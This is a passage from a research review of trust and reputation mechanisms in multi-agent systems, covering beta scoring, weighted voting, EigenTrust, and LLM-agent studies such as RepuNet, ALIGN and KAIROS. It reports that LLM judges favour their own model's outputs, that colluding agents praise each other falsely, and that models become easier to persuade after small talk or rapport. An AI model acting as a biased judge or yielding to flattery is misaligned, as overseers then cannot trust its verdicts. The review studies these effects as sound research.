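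Jerker Denrell, who studies organisations and decision-making, described the same effect among people in *Why Most People Disapprove of Me* (2005). He called the mechanism experience sampling. People's impressions depend on which encounters they have, and they avoid those who made a bad impression on them, so a mistaken bad impression tends to last longer than a mistaken good one. The effect can arise even when people interpret what they see without bias, just as it arises in R although R scores every outcome correctly.

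A forgetting factor doesn't solve the problem and can make it worse. While R ignores a sender, fading shrinks both counts in proportion, so s stays larger than r and the score rises towards 0.5 without reaching it. Forgetting also limits how large a lead a good sender can build up, so a bad run long enough to exclude it will eventually come, though this may take a very long time if forgetting is slow. A slightly lower threshold does help. With a threshold of 0.45 and a forgetting factor of 0.9, R would again accept a sender it had dropped after one wrong message, once the counts had faded for 15 steps.

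R can also give newcomers more credit by starting every sender with three imaginary right messages and one wrong. The lead then has to fall by three instead of one, which cuts the chance of losing the good sender from 1/4 to (1/4)³, or 1.6 per cent. But this also helps bad senders. Before dropping a sender that is right 40 per cent of the time, R accepts an average of 5 messages without the imaginary ones and 15 with them.

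Occasional trial acceptance deals with the cause more directly. R might accept 5 per cent of the messages from senders it has excluded, chosen at random, and score the results. A sender that is right 80 per cent of the time and has just fallen to a lead of −1 needs fewer than two trials on average to get back to 0, so it regains its place after sending about 33 messages. The drawback is that R also accepts messages from senders that should stay excluded. If a sender is right 20 per cent of the time, R accepts about 5 of every 100 messages it sends, and about 4 of those are wrong. R can limit the harm by holding trials when little depends on the answer. Sometimes R can score a message without acting on it. For example, if A forecasts a price, R can record the forecast and score A when the market closes.

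### Votes as verdicts

Even when every message has an outcome, someone or something has to produce the verdict. Von Sydow and colleagues point out that outcome-based updating treats the final verdict as entirely reliable, which it rarely is. In many systems of software agents, the verdict comes from other agents.

*Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) proposes such a system for a knowledge base that many agents write and review together. An agent contributes an item, and if the item is contested, reviewers discuss it and vote, with more weight given to those with better reputations. The system then updates a beta score for each agent. An accepted contribution or a vote that matches the final decision counts as a success, and a rejected contribution or a vote on the losing side counts as a failure. The score again measures agreement, here with a weighted majority.

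How often a reviewer agrees with the majority can be good evidence of its accuracy. If five reviewers are each right 80 per cent of the time and err independently, their majority is right 94 per cent of the time, so a reviewer that often opposes the majority is probably often wrong. This reasoning fails when reviewers share their errors, as agents built on the same language model may. For example, if four of the five reviewers always vote alike and are right 80 per cent of the time, they always form the majority, and their scores climb towards 1. If the fifth errs independently and is right 95 per cent of the time, it agrees with them only when both sides are right or both are wrong, which is 77 per cent of the time. The most accurate reviewer therefore gets the lowest score, and its later votes count for less.

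Johnson names shared models as a basic limit of the design. He also concedes that his argument for why honest agents should rise to the top is circular, because it assumes that they already hold most of the voting weight. At most, the argument shows that an honest majority would preserve itself, which a dishonest majority could also do.

Johnson's simulation tested how well the scheme works when the majority is unreliable. Its 100 agents were scripts, not language models, and came in seven types. Some voted according to an item's true quality, some approved everything, some copied the reviewer with the highest reputation, and some manipulated votes or malfunctioned. Five reviewers judged each item. A vote earned credit for matching the weighted majority, but the program reversed 15 per cent of these signals at random. With 40 per cent honest agents, 82.6 per cent of accepted items were good,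 against 79.1 per cent under a plain majority vote. With 25 per cent honest agents, the figures were 80.7 and 74.0 per cent. Removing only the reputation weights lowered the share of good items by 3.2 and 6.9 percentage points respectively.

Agreement with the majority identified useful reviewers even when three agents in four were not honest. But the simulation favoured the method, because the honest agents all voted according to the truth while the others failed in several different ways, which made the honest agents the largest group that agreed. The test did not include a large group of well-meaning agents who all made the same mistake.

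Hiding the votes until everyone had voted made a bigger difference than reputation. When votes were visible, the share of good items fell by 8.2 points in the milder setting and 8.6 in the harsher one. A reviewer that copies one with a good reputation adds no information to the verdict but gets the same credit as a reviewer that checked the item, so open voting makes both the decision and the scores less reliable.

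Johnson also replayed 1,670 notes from Community Notes, the system in which users of the social network X rate one another's corrections to posts. On notes with 5 to 15 ratings, the weighted system matched the programme's classification 99.5 per cent of the time, against 98.0 for an unweighted vote. On notes with more than 200 ratings, it did worse than the unweighted vote, matching 95.0 per cent of the time against 98.2. Weighting seems most useful where there are few votes, though the benchmark is another rating system's decisions, which may be mistaken.

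The protocol also has a version of the exclusion problem. An agent needs a minimum score to submit anything, and the decay rule shrinks an inactive agent's evidence but leaves its score unchanged, so an agent that drops below the minimum can't recover by waiting. Newcomers are at less risk, because they start at 0.5 and Johnson's design sends their contributions to a separate queue for low-stakes topics. If a dispute later overturns an accepted item, the protocol strongly penalizes every agent that approved it, which adds new evidence to a record that otherwise depends on the original vote.

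### Language models as judges

A single language model can replace the panel, and many developers use one because it can grade an answer in seconds. Its errors then enter every record. If a judge gets 15 per cent of verdicts wrong at random, a sender that is right 80 per cent of the time appears right 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.15, or 71 per cent, of the time. A sender that guesses by coin flip still appears right half the time, so the two become harder to tell apart. Under the acceptance rule above, the chance that R wrongly excludes the good sender rises from 25 to 41 per cent.

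R can correct for random errors if it knows how common they are. It subtracts the judge's error rate e from the observed share and divides the result by 1 − 2e, which here turns 0.71 back into 0.80. A developer can estimate e by testing the judge on questions with known answers. The developer has to repeat the test for each kind of task and each new judging model, since the choice of judge can matter as much as it did for Ebrahimi and colleagues.

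Errors that favour particular senders do more harm. One is self-preference, a judge's tendency to rate its own model's output too highly. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng studied it in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), using models that are now old, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. The models could tell their own summaries from others' better than chance, and the better a model became at this through extra training, the more it favoured its own summaries.

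Suppose two senders are each right 70 per cent of the time, and the second runs on the same model as the judge. If the judge catches all of the first sender's errors but passes half of the second's, their records will approach 70 and 85 per cent. More messages only make R more confident in this false difference, and correcting for the judge's overall error rate cannot remove it. The developer would have to check the judge's verdicts separately for each sender, or use a judge unrelated to any of them.

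### Measured results

R doesn't need a vote or a judge when it can measure how a message affects its own work. *Socio-cognitive agent-oriented evolutionary algorithm with trust-based optimization* (Urbańczyk, Czech and colleagues, 2025) builds a trust score this way. The agents search for the input that gives a mathematical function its lowest value. Each agent keeps a small population of candidate solutions and improves it by recombination and random change, much as in natural selection. At regular intervals, it requests some solutions from another agent, picked at random.

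The receiver first evaluates the solutions it is sent. If their average value is far worse than that of its own solutions (more than twice as high, in one version), it discards them and lowers its trust in the sender by one point. Otherwise it blends parts of them into its own solutions, using more the more it trusts the sender. If its own average then improves, it raises its trust by one point; otherwise its trust stays the same.

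Two features protect these agents from selective feedback. First, the receiver scores even the offers it rejects, which it can do because evaluating a solution only requires putting numbers into the function. Second, it picks partners at random regardless of their scores, and trust never falls below 1, so a distrusted sender keeps getting chances to earn trust. The function also gives a solution the same value however many agents like it, whereas in Johnson's system a contributor earns credit for a popular but mistaken item until someone successfully disputes it.

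But a measured improvement depends on more than the sender's quality. The same solutions may help a weak receiver and do nothing for a strong one, so a score can increasingly understate the sender's quality as the receiver gets better. Senders also pass on more and better solutions to agents they trust, so a low score may reflect the sender's caution towards R. A sender loses a point only when its material is bad enough for R to reject, not when R uses the material without benefit.

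Urbańczyk and colleagues compared five set-ups of their algorithm with a standard one, in which groups exchange their best solutions on a fixed schedule. Two set-ups used private trust scores and three used a shared reputation. The results varied widely with the problem. On the largest version of one noisy test function, a set-up with private trust reached an average value of 98,000, against 640,000 for the standard algorithm, where lower is better. On another function of the same size, the same set-up ended at 18 and the standard algorithm at 0.06. The set-ups also differed in the number of agents and in how they blended solutions. No comparison removed only the scores and kept the blending, so the experiments don't show how much of any gain came from trust.

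## How agents use what others say about a sender

Every rule so far requires R to have dealt with the sender before, but in a large population it usually hasn't. Suppose 1,000 agents exchange messages with partners picked at random, and each has received 100 messages. R has then heard from about 95 of the other 999 agents, mostly once each, and has no record of nine in ten. A sender C that is new to R has also sent 100 messages on average, so about 95 other agents have dealt with it, and R can ask them. Researchers use the term "witness" for an agent that reports on its own dealings with a sender.

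### When to ask, and how to add up the answers

*TRAVOS* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006) sets out the steps for networks of shared computers, where programs owned by different organisations form temporary alliances. Each agent calculates a sender's beta score and its own confidence in that score. Confidence is the probability, under the beta curve, that the sender's true reliability lies within a chosen margin of the score. With a margin of 0.1, R's confidence is 0.58 for A, 0.34 for B and 0.20 for C, though A and B both score 0.75. The agent asks witnesses only when its confidence is below a set minimum. If the minimum is 0.5, R asks about B and C but relies on its own record for A, because more reports on A would add little accuracy and might mislead it.

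Each witness reports how many right and wrong messages it has received from the sender, and R adds these counts to its own. If a witness W has received 18 right messages and 2 wrong ones from C, R's score for C rises from 0.50 to 19/22, or 0.86. Teacy and colleagues point out that R would have reached the same score by receiving those 20 messages itself, provided that C treats R and W alike and W reports truthfully. R and W must also agree on what counts as a right message.

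Adding counts goes wrong when the same evidence is counted twice. Suppose R adds W's 18 right and 2 wrong to its own record, and W later asks R about C and adds R's answer. W now has 36 right and 4 wrong, and is more confident, though the counts come from the same 20 messages. Klos and La Poutré (2004), in *Decentralized reputation-based trust for assessing agent reliability under aggregate feedback*, avoid this by having linked agents exchange only the counts from the current round.

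### Weighing a witness

Either condition may fail. A witness that competes with C may understate C's reliability, and a close partner of C may exaggerate it. C may also take more care over its messages to W than over those to R, so that even an honest report from W misleads R.

R could ignore reports that differ from the rest, but this works only if most witnesses are accurate. Johnson's voting scheme had the same weakness. Teacy and colleagues instead judge each witness by how accurate its earlier reports were. This also identifies honest witnesses whose experience doesn't carry over to R.

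In a simplified version, W reports that C sent 18 right and 2 wrong messages, while another witness, V, reports 2 right and 8 wrong. For each witness, R looks up the last ten senders that the witness described and R then dealt with. W's description matched R's later experience in 2 cases and V's in 9, so R multiplies W's counts by 0.2 and V's by 0.9.

| Witness | Report on C (right, wrong) | Weight | Counts that R adds |
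|---|---|---|---|
| W | 18, 2 | 0.2 | 3.6, 0.4 |
| V | 2, 8 | 0.9 | 1.8, 7.2 |
| Total | 20, 10 | | 5.4, 7.6 |
| Score for C | 0.66 | | 0.43 |

A receiver that follows senders scoring above one half would have accepted C's message on the unweighted reports, but rejects it on the weighted ones. The weighting also cuts the evidence from 30 messages to 13, which rightly lowers R's confidence in the score. If R has dealt with C directly, it adds those dealings at full weight.

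R can check a witness only on senders that both of them have dealt with, and such senders are scarce in a population where few agents have dealings in common. A new witness has no record as a witness, so R faces the newcomer problem again. The weighting also wastes some information. If nearly every sender that W praises turns out badly, R could treat W's praise as a warning instead of giving it almost no weight.

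In Jøsang and Ismail's full system, an agent's feedback about others counts for more if the agent itself has a good reputation. This is easier because R can reuse a score it already has. Klos and La Poutré instead keep an agent's reliability at a task separate from its reliability in judging other agents, because an agent that always reports fires correctly may know little about its colleagues.

Two other systems give R more sources to use. In ReGreT (Sabater and Sierra, 2001), if no witness knows C, R can use the reputation of agents that have social relations with C, or what R already knows about agents in C's role. FIRE (Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt, 2006) adds references that the sender supplies. C asks a satisfied partner for a signed rating and shows it to R, so R doesn't have to search for witnesses. C will show only its best ratings, so R should treat them as an upper limit.

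### Averaging over a whole population

In all these schemes, R weights witnesses' reports by its own experience with those witnesses. R could also ask other agents how they rate the witnesses, and ask still others how they rate those agents. In *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina extend this chain of ratings across the whole population to give each agent a single score that applies throughout it. They designed the algorithm for file-sharing networks, in which malicious members answered requests with fake files.

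Each agent subtracts its bad dealings with every other agent from its good ones and replaces negative results by zero. It then divides by the total, so that the trust it gives out adds up to 1. Without this division, an agent could give its friends arbitrarily high ratings. All agents start with equal standing, and each round recalculates it:

new standing of k = sum over all agents j of (standing of j × share of j's trust that goes to k)

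R's record of A is 8 right and 2 wrong, a difference of 6, and its record of B is 2 right and none wrong, a difference of 2. R divides its trust in proportion to these differences, giving 0.75 to A and 0.25 to B. A divides its trust equally between R and B, and B has had good dealings only with A.

| | Trust from R | Trust from A | Trust from B | Standing at start | After one round | Final standing |
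|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | – | 0.50 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| A | 0.75 | – | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.50 | – | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.29 |

Repeating the calculation leaves the final scores unchanged. A's score, for instance, is 0.75 × 0.24 + 1 × 0.29, which is 0.47 again. In a simulated network of 1,000 members, the scores settled in fewer than ten rounds. The final scores form the principal eigenvector of the table of trust shares, which gives the method its name.

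These scores are relative. Three agents that are right 60 per cent of the time could produce the same table as three that are right 95 per cent of the time, so R cannot infer from A's standing of 0.47 how likely A's next message is to be right. A score of zero may belong to a stranger or to an agent with a bad record. Kamvar and colleagues also let an agent combine the shared score with its own ratings, so that it can avoid a partner that has served it badly even if that partner has served everyone else well.

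The plain average has a more serious defect, which is why the algorithm needs a few agents that the designers trust from the start. Imagine a group whose members give all their trust to one another, while outsiders give the group 2 per cent of theirs. Trust flows into the group in every round and never leaves, so in the end the group holds all of it. Kamvar and colleagues therefore have every agent place a fixed share a of its trust in the pre-trusted agents. If a is 0.1 and no pre-trusted agent belongs to the group, the group's total standing G settles where

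G = 0.9 × (G + 0.02 × (1 − G))

which gives 15 per cent. If outsiders give the group 10 per cent of their trust instead of 2, it ends with 47 per cent, so the anchor limits the damage without removing it. If one of the pre-trusted agents belongs to the group, the protection is largely gone. Agents that have no good dealings with anyone also fall back on the pre-trusted ones.

In the simulations, 63 good members, three of them pre-trusted, faced malicious members that acted independently and made up as much as 70 per cent of the network. When members chose their sources by standing, about 10 per cent of downloads were fake files. Honest mistakes alone accounted for 5 per cent. In a network of 20 good members, always choosing the source with the highest standing led one member to dominate the uploads, a different one in each run. Choosing at random in proportion to standing, with a 10 per cent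 chance of trying a member with zero standing, kept the busiest member's share of uploads at 8 per cent and gave newcomers a chance to be chosen.

EigenTrust assumes that agents who provide good files also give honest ratings, which Klos and La Poutré refuse to assume. An agent can provide good files and still vouch for others that don't. Donato, Paniccia and colleagues report that EigenTrust resists three kinds of coalition attack well but does poorly against one that combines two kinds of malicious members.

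### Gossip in words: RepuNet

An LLM agent can pass on more than two counts. It can describe what a sender did and under what circumstances, and say what it thinks of it. The listener then has to form an opinion from this description. In the systems researchers have built so far, a language model does that too, without a formula.

Ren, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, built a reputation system called RepuNet and tested it on groups of 20 agents. After each encounter, an agent records its opinion of its partner as a sentence or two and a number from −1 to 1, which it revises when they meet again. It also rates itself based on how it thinks others see it. It then decides whether to keep dealing with the partner, which forms or cuts a link between them.

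If an encounter with another agent pleased or displeased an agent, it may tell a third agent about the encounter. The listener first rates the gossip's credibility on a five-point scale, taking into account its opinion of the gossiper and how much earlier gossip it has found unbelievable. It then revises its opinion of the agent being discussed and may cut its link to that agent, but it cannot form a new link from gossip alone.

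The three scenarios all set an agent's own interest against the group's. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents that cooperate get 3 points each and two that refuse get 1 each, but an agent that refuses while its partner cooperates gets 5 and leaves the partner with nothing. The second scenario asks agents to join a voluntary energy-saving programme. In the third, one agent invests money that doubles in the hands of another, which has promised to share the proceeds and may break its word. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the prompts described ten of the agents as self-interested and ten as altruistic. The main runs used GPT-4o mini, five times per scenario. The figures below are average rates of cooperation over the last five rounds, in per cent:

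| Condition | Prisoner's Dilemma | Energy programme | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93 | 85 | 98 |
| Opinions without gossip | 90 | 81 | 96 |
| Gossip without stored opinions | 46 | 29 | 26 |
| Neither | 9 | 19 | 17 |

Nearly all of the benefit came from the agents' own stored opinions. Adding gossip raised cooperation by only 2 to 4 points, no more than the typical spread between runs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, gossip alone did much better than having neither, though results varied widely between runs. The small gain from adding gossip is not very surprising, because in a group of 20, agents that can keep the partners they like soon have first-hand experience of most of those who matter to them. The experiment therefore barely tests how useful gossip is when agents lack that experience. Two other models gave similar results in the Prisoner's Dilemma, with 95 per cent cooperation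 under the full system and 10 and 25 per cent without it.

Ren and colleagues also traced the links between agents and found that those with good reputations formed dense clusters, while those that exploited others ended up with few links or none. The published pictures come from single runs, but across all five runs, agents that cooperated more also had clearly better reputations. The clusters protect cooperators even if no agent changes its behavior, because agents choose their partners and a defector with no links cannot exploit anyone.

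In the energy scenario, about 90 per cent of the gossip was positive, and the agents that others talked about most had better reputations. Ren and colleagues contrast this with people, who are more inclined to pass on bad news. The model may tend to praise, or it may equally have had more good behaviour to report, because 85 per cent of the agents were taking part in the programme by the end. If the model does tend to praise, a receiver would learn from gossip which agents to seek out but seldom which to avoid.

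### Indirect reciprocity

Theorists have long studied indirect reciprocity, in which agents cooperate even though they never meet twice. R cannot expect C to return a favour, but it may help C because C has helped others, and because third parties will hear that R helped. In the image-scoring model of Nowak and Sigmund (1998), an agent's score goes up by one when it helps and down by one when it refuses, and donors help only those whose score is high enough. The rule ignores the reason for a refusal, so an agent that refuses to help a notorious free-rider loses a point just as if it had refused a generous partner. Later models therefore also include the recipient's reputation, so that refusing to help an agent with a bad reputation does not damage the refuser's own.

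Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, test LLM agents on this problem with a system called ALIGN. They criticize earlier work, including RepuNet, for planting altruists in the group, and their own prompts tell every agent to care only about its own long-run payoff. In the basic game, a donor can pay a cost c to give a recipient a larger benefit b. Partners never meet again, and each agent alternates between the two roles. After each round, the recipient posts a message about the donor to a permanent log that everyone can read, in one of five tones from praise to harsh criticism.

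Whether a selfish agent should cooperate depends on how much it values the future. Let γ be the value, in today's terms, of one point received a round later. If donors help only recipients about whom no one has reported a refusal, an agent that always helps pays c now, receives b in the next round, pays again in the one after, and so on:

−c + γb − γ²c + γ³b − … = (γb − c) / (1 − γ²)

An agent that refuses gets 0 now and nothing later, so helping is worthwhile when γ is at least c/b. This holds only if the game has no known last round and reports are true. If agents know which round is last, nobody has a reason to help in it, so refusing in the round before forfeits no future help, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A recipient's payoff doesn't depend on what it posts, so it has no incentive either to lie or to tell the truth. Universal refusal is also stable, so in theory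 gossip can support cooperation but won't necessarily do so.

In the open-ended game without gossip, six of the eight models never helped, and the other two helped in 8 and 36 per cent of rounds. With gossip, the rates ranged from 60 to 100 per cent. Unlike in RepuNet, gossip accounted for nearly all of the helping, because agents that never meet the same partner twice have no other information about each other.

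The models differed in whether they responded to the incentives. The reported payoffs fit a cost of 1 and a benefit of 5, so cooperation should be worthwhile when γ is at least 0.2. OpenAI's o4-mini, one of the models that reason at length before answering, cooperated 98 per cent of the time at γ = 0.99, 97 per cent at 0.5 and 1 per cent at 0.1, as the formula predicts. GPT-4o mini cooperated 99 to 100 per cent of the time at all three values, and some of the simpler chat models also cooperated in games with a known end. A high rate of cooperation in such a model is poor evidence that reputation caused it. RepuNet's main results come from GPT-4o mini, but the model cooperated at low rates there without reputation, so it does not cooperate under all conditions.

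Agents praised nearly all cooperation in their messages. When a donor refused, the reasoning models criticised the refusal in about three cases out of four, while the chat models stayed neutral about as often. Zhu and colleagues also replaced the messages with a 1 or 0. Cooperation fell sharply unless the prompts defined the digits, and even then several models did worse than with words. This is an argument for gossip in words when agents from different builders have not agreed on a common scale, since agents can understand a sentence without one. In most cases the agents also earned more than two colluding defectors who praised each other falsely.

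### Private and mistaken opinions

Public messages give everyone the same information, and the classical models depend heavily on that. In *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (2018), Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues examined eight well-known norms, all of which sustain cooperation when everybody agrees on who is good. When the simulated agents instead kept private opinions, saw only some of the interactions and occasionally misread one, most of the norms were no longer stable. Even where a norm took hold, cooperation could drop considerably when errors were common.

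A single error is enough to make agents' opinions diverge, even if they all apply the same norm correctly. Suppose R misreads one of C's actions and decides that C is bad. R then refuses to help C, which is right given what R believes. A and B, who don't know about the error, see R refuse to help a good agent and lower their opinion of R. Any agent that still thinks well of R and sees A refuse to help R then has a reason to think less of A.

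ALIGN leaves out this situation by design. The recipient always sees the donor's action correctly, and every agent reads the same log of gossip, although the messages in it can be false or badly judged. The runs were also short. An agent that always helped finished with an image score of 4, so each agent decided only four times as a donor, which left little time for disagreements to spread.

RepuNet comes closer, since its agents hold private opinions and each piece of gossip reaches one listener. But Ren and colleagues didn't vary how often agents misread an encounter. Partners can also meet again, so an agent can correct a false opinion first-hand as long as it keeps the link. The study never removed the credibility rating on its own, though that rating is the part of the two systems closest to a decision about whether to accept a message. An experiment on Hilbe's question would need LLM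 agents that rarely meet twice, gossip privately and misread a known share of what they see.

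## How agreement and shared group membership create affinity

A written opinion of a partner, such as those RepuNet's agents store, can reflect the partner's reliability, but it can also reflect affinity if the partner was pleasant or often agreed with the agent. Experimenters have produced affinity in LLM agents by showing them a history of agreement, letting them chat with a peer first, or giving sender and receiver the same group label or persona (a character the model is told to play).

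Affinity can be mistaken for trust because both affect the next decision in the same way. If agent R accepts nine of a sender's ten messages, an observer cannot tell from the count whether R has found the sender reliable or just has an affinity for it. R may not be able to tell either if it keeps one score for both.

### A score that mixes the two

Suppose R estimates how often each sender was right and how often it agreed with R, and mixes the two with a weight w between 0 and 1:

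score = (1 − w) × reliability + w × affinity

Sender D was right in nine of ten messages but agreed with R in only four. Sender E was right in six of ten and agreed with R in nine. Jøsang and Ismail's formula turns each count into an estimate.

| Sender | Reliability | Affinity | Score at w = 0 | Score at w = 0.25 | Score at w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
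| E | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.71 |

E overtakes D once w exceeds 0.375. If D continues to be right on 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions and E on 60 per cent, and their errors are independent, they will disagree on 42 questions in 100. D will be right on 36 of those, so a receiver that always follows E will be right on only 6.

The affinity term can also feed itself. When R accepts E's messages, its beliefs move towards E's, and the two then agree more often.

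An experimenter can only estimate an LLM agent's w from outside, by changing the agreement, the friendliness or the label while keeping everything else fixed, and seeing whether acceptance changes.

### A history of agreement: KAIROS

Song, Pala and colleagues (2026) studied past agreement in *Measuring and Mitigating Rapport Bias of Large Language Models*. Their benchmark, KAIROS, simulates a quiz that a model takes alongside other agents. The model first answers each multiple-choice question alone several times, which shows which answer it prefers and how strongly it favors that answer. The experimenters then script the peers' answers based on the model's spread of answers, and show the model these scripted answers along with a history of earlier rounds.

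That history sets how often each peer agreed with the model, from 0 to 100 per cent, but not how often the peer was right. Song's team calls this rate of agreement rapport, and called it trust in an earlier version of the paper, but it is affinity as this report uses the term.

In the current round the peers either support the model's first answer or oppose it. Opposition comes in an easy form and a hard form, in which the hint towards the right answer is indirect. Two measures record what happens next. Resistance is the share of originally right answers that stay right, and utility is the share of originally wrong answers that the model corrects. If the model was right on a share p of the questions when alone, its accuracy among peers is

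p × resistance + (1 − p) × utility

The earlier version breaks the results down by rapport. For Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model, the figures in per cent were:

| Peers' behaviour | Measure | No past agreement | Full past agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Resistance | 95.4 | 99.2 |
| Support | Utility | 9.2 | 2.9 |
| Easy opposition | Resistance | 73.6 | 51.2 |
| Easy opposition | Utility | 67.1 | 72.5 |
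| Hard opposition | Resistance | 67.5 | 54.0 |

Rapport made the model follow its peers more, whether they were right or wrong. The other models in that version, from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, showed the same pattern. Under easy opposition, full agreement in the past lowered the model's resistance by 22.4 points and raised its utility by 5.4 points. By the formula above, those changes make a model more accurate overall only if it was wrong on more than four questions in five to begin with. A model that was initially right on 65 per cent would end at 59 per cent accuracy with full rapport, against 71 per cent with none. Rapport changed which answer the model chose but hardly affected its confidence.

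These figures do not prove that the model was partial. A receiver that is usually right has some reason to consider a sender reliable when the sender agrees with it, as the Bayesian calculation for belief-based updating showed. KAIROS cannot distinguish that inference from liking, because it never tells the model how accurate its peers have been. It does show that the model gave agreement too much weight in these quizzes.

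#### Attempts to reduce the effect

Song and colleagues first tried prompts, including an instruction to be confident and independent. In the final version of the paper, models of up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) were 5.65 per cent less accurate among peers than alone, and this instruction increased the loss to 11.25 per cent. In larger models, it turned a loss of 3.64 per cent into a gain of 0.12 per cent. An instruction to reflect on the first answer and revise it harmed the smaller models and did little for the larger ones. Because the loss is measured against the model's accuracy without peers, a prompt can increase the loss partly by raising that accuracy.

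Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples with correct answers, mostly made models more likely to change their answers. In the earlier version, it raised utility by about 7 points and lowered resistance by about 16. Under easy opposition, a small Llama model corrected 94.5 per cent of its errors after training, up from 44 per cent. However, the trained models also gave up more of their right answers.

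Reinforcement learning worked better than fine-tuning, giving accuracies 12.3 per cent higher when the model was alone and 16.4 per cent higher among peers. The method, Group Relative Policy Optimisation, samples several answers to the same question and strengthens those that earn more reward than the group's average. The best variant, which used an ordinary prompt and rewarded only the outcome, reached 65.6 per cent alone and 60.7 per cent among peers. Including peers during training made larger models about 4 per cent more robust, while training without them made models less robust. But the susceptibility remained, as reinforcement learning lifted the resistance of Qwen2.5-14B only from 54.0 to 57.7 per cent at full rapport and under hard opposition.

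### Small talk, and what models say about trust

A sender with no history can try to create goodwill by being friendly. In *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues compared three ways to create goodwill between models. In the first, the sender chatted with the receiver for three turns, under one of eight sets of instructions. In the second, the experimenters inserted a prewritten friendly conversation, which in some scripts presented the two as established collaborators. In the third, the receiver's own instructions described an existing relationship, with or without an added chat. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3, all since replaced by newer ones, and each talked only to a copy of itself.

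The experimenters then measured trust through both what the receiver said and what it did. They gave it an 18-question scale that psychologists use for close relationships, which covers dependability, predictability and faith in the other's future conduct. They also gave it investment games much like the one in RepuNet's tests. Finally, they tested whether the sender could persuade it to change its position. Each result is the change from the answer that the same model gave in a fresh conversation.

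On the questionnaire, GPT-4o reported much more faith in its partner after friendly talk, even when the talk was scripted. Gemini also reported more faith and rated its partner as more predictable, while DeepSeek's answers barely changed. No model's dependability score rose significantly, and Gemini's fell. The lack of a rise is fairly sensible, since three turns of small talk are no evidence of dependability, but they are not good grounds for faith either. Buyl and colleagues suspect that social cues and sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to say what pleases, account for much of the stated trust.

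In the investment games, the models cooperated readily, mainly when stakes were low and no distrust had developed. The persuasion test is the measure closest to accepting a message. In that test, every trust-building strategy made the models easier to persuade, even though the arguments stayed the same.

Stated trust did not predict this behaviour. The correlation between the questionnaire and the behavioural measures ranged from small to strongly negative. The scoring may partly explain this. If a model's first answer was already the most trusting option, its score could only stay level or fall, and models reached that maximum on different questions. Even so, a developer who asks an agent whether it trusts a peer should not expect the reply to show how easily that peer can persuade it.

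### Shared labels and the growth of goodwill

Affinity can form without conversation. In the 1970s the psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues sorted people into meaningless groups, which psychologists call minimal groups, and found that members favoured their own group when sharing out rewards.

Lee (2026), in *Human-like In-Group Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Model Agents*, ran a simulation on the same principle. Each run had 500 turns and 20 agents, half in a group called Kappa and half in one called Tilon. Every agent held a score between 0 and 1 for each of the others, starting at 0.5. On each turn the program paired an agent with a random partner, and the agent chose one of six actions. Cooperating raised the score by 0.20, complimenting raised it by 0.15, and criticizing lowered it by 0.15. The model received its current scores before it chose, so past kindness could influence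 its choice.

Lee calls these scores trust, but no action in the simulation can turn out to be right or wrong. The scores record goodwill, so they measure affinity.

All six models favoured their own group when the prompts showed the partner's label, but none did when the prompts hid it. A third condition also showed the labels, but limited each agent to two cooperative actions or alliance offers in every ten of its turns. The table gives the average gap between scores for insiders and outsiders after 500 turns, and the difference in how much a single action raised the score.

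| Model | Difference per action, labels visible | Gap in score, labels visible | Gap in score, cooperation limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.054 | 0.100 | 0.062 |
| Falcon-3-10B | 0.021 | 0.046 | 0.043 |
| Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.022 | 0.038 | 0.013 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.019 | 0.033 | 0.009 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.018 | 0.033 | 0.031 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.011 | 0.014 | 0.000 |

The gaps are modest, and for five of the six models they are less than a twentieth of the scale. The standardised effect sizes, from 0.84 to 4.52, measure how consistently the gap appeared across 20 matched pairs of runs, not how large it was. Lee warns against reading them by the usual benchmarks, in which 0.8 counts as large.

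Llama complimented insiders 12 percentage points more often than outsiders, and took the neutral action towards outsiders correspondingly more often. The models did not attack outsiders. A developer who counted only how often each kind of action occurred, without recording who received it, would have missed Llama's bias.

Scarcity reduced the gap in every model, although an established theory in psychology predicts that competition for resources increases hostility between groups. The design may explain this, because once an agent had used up its allowance, the program replaced any further cooperation with a neutral action, so the agent had fewer chances to favour anyone.

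Lee also notes that the gaps were still growing after 500 turns and expects longer runs to widen them, but in this simulation that seems doubtful over the long term. Scores cannot pass 1, nothing makes them fade, and some models compliment often (about 85 per cent of Llama's actions, for example). Four compliments raise a score from 0.5 to 1, so outsiders should eventually catch up, though they might not in a system with a forgetting factor.

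*Toward a Social Psychology of AI* (2026), by the same researcher, also reports human-like bias between minimal groups of language-model agents.

### Shared labels and wrong answers

Goodwill affects a receiver's accuracy only if it changes what the receiver believes. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested this with 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each model answered questions on perception, knowledge and reasoning after seeing seven peers give the same wrong answer. With no mention of groups, the models dropped their own answer for the peers' answer in 13.3 per cent of trials. The table shows the rates when peers carried a label.

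| Grouping | Wrong majority from the model's own group | Wrong majority from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Blue or green, without explanation | 16.4 | 4.2 |
| AI assistants or humans | 17.4 | 11.8 |
| Own model family or GPT models | 16.4 | 6.9 |
| Average | 16.7 | 7.6 |

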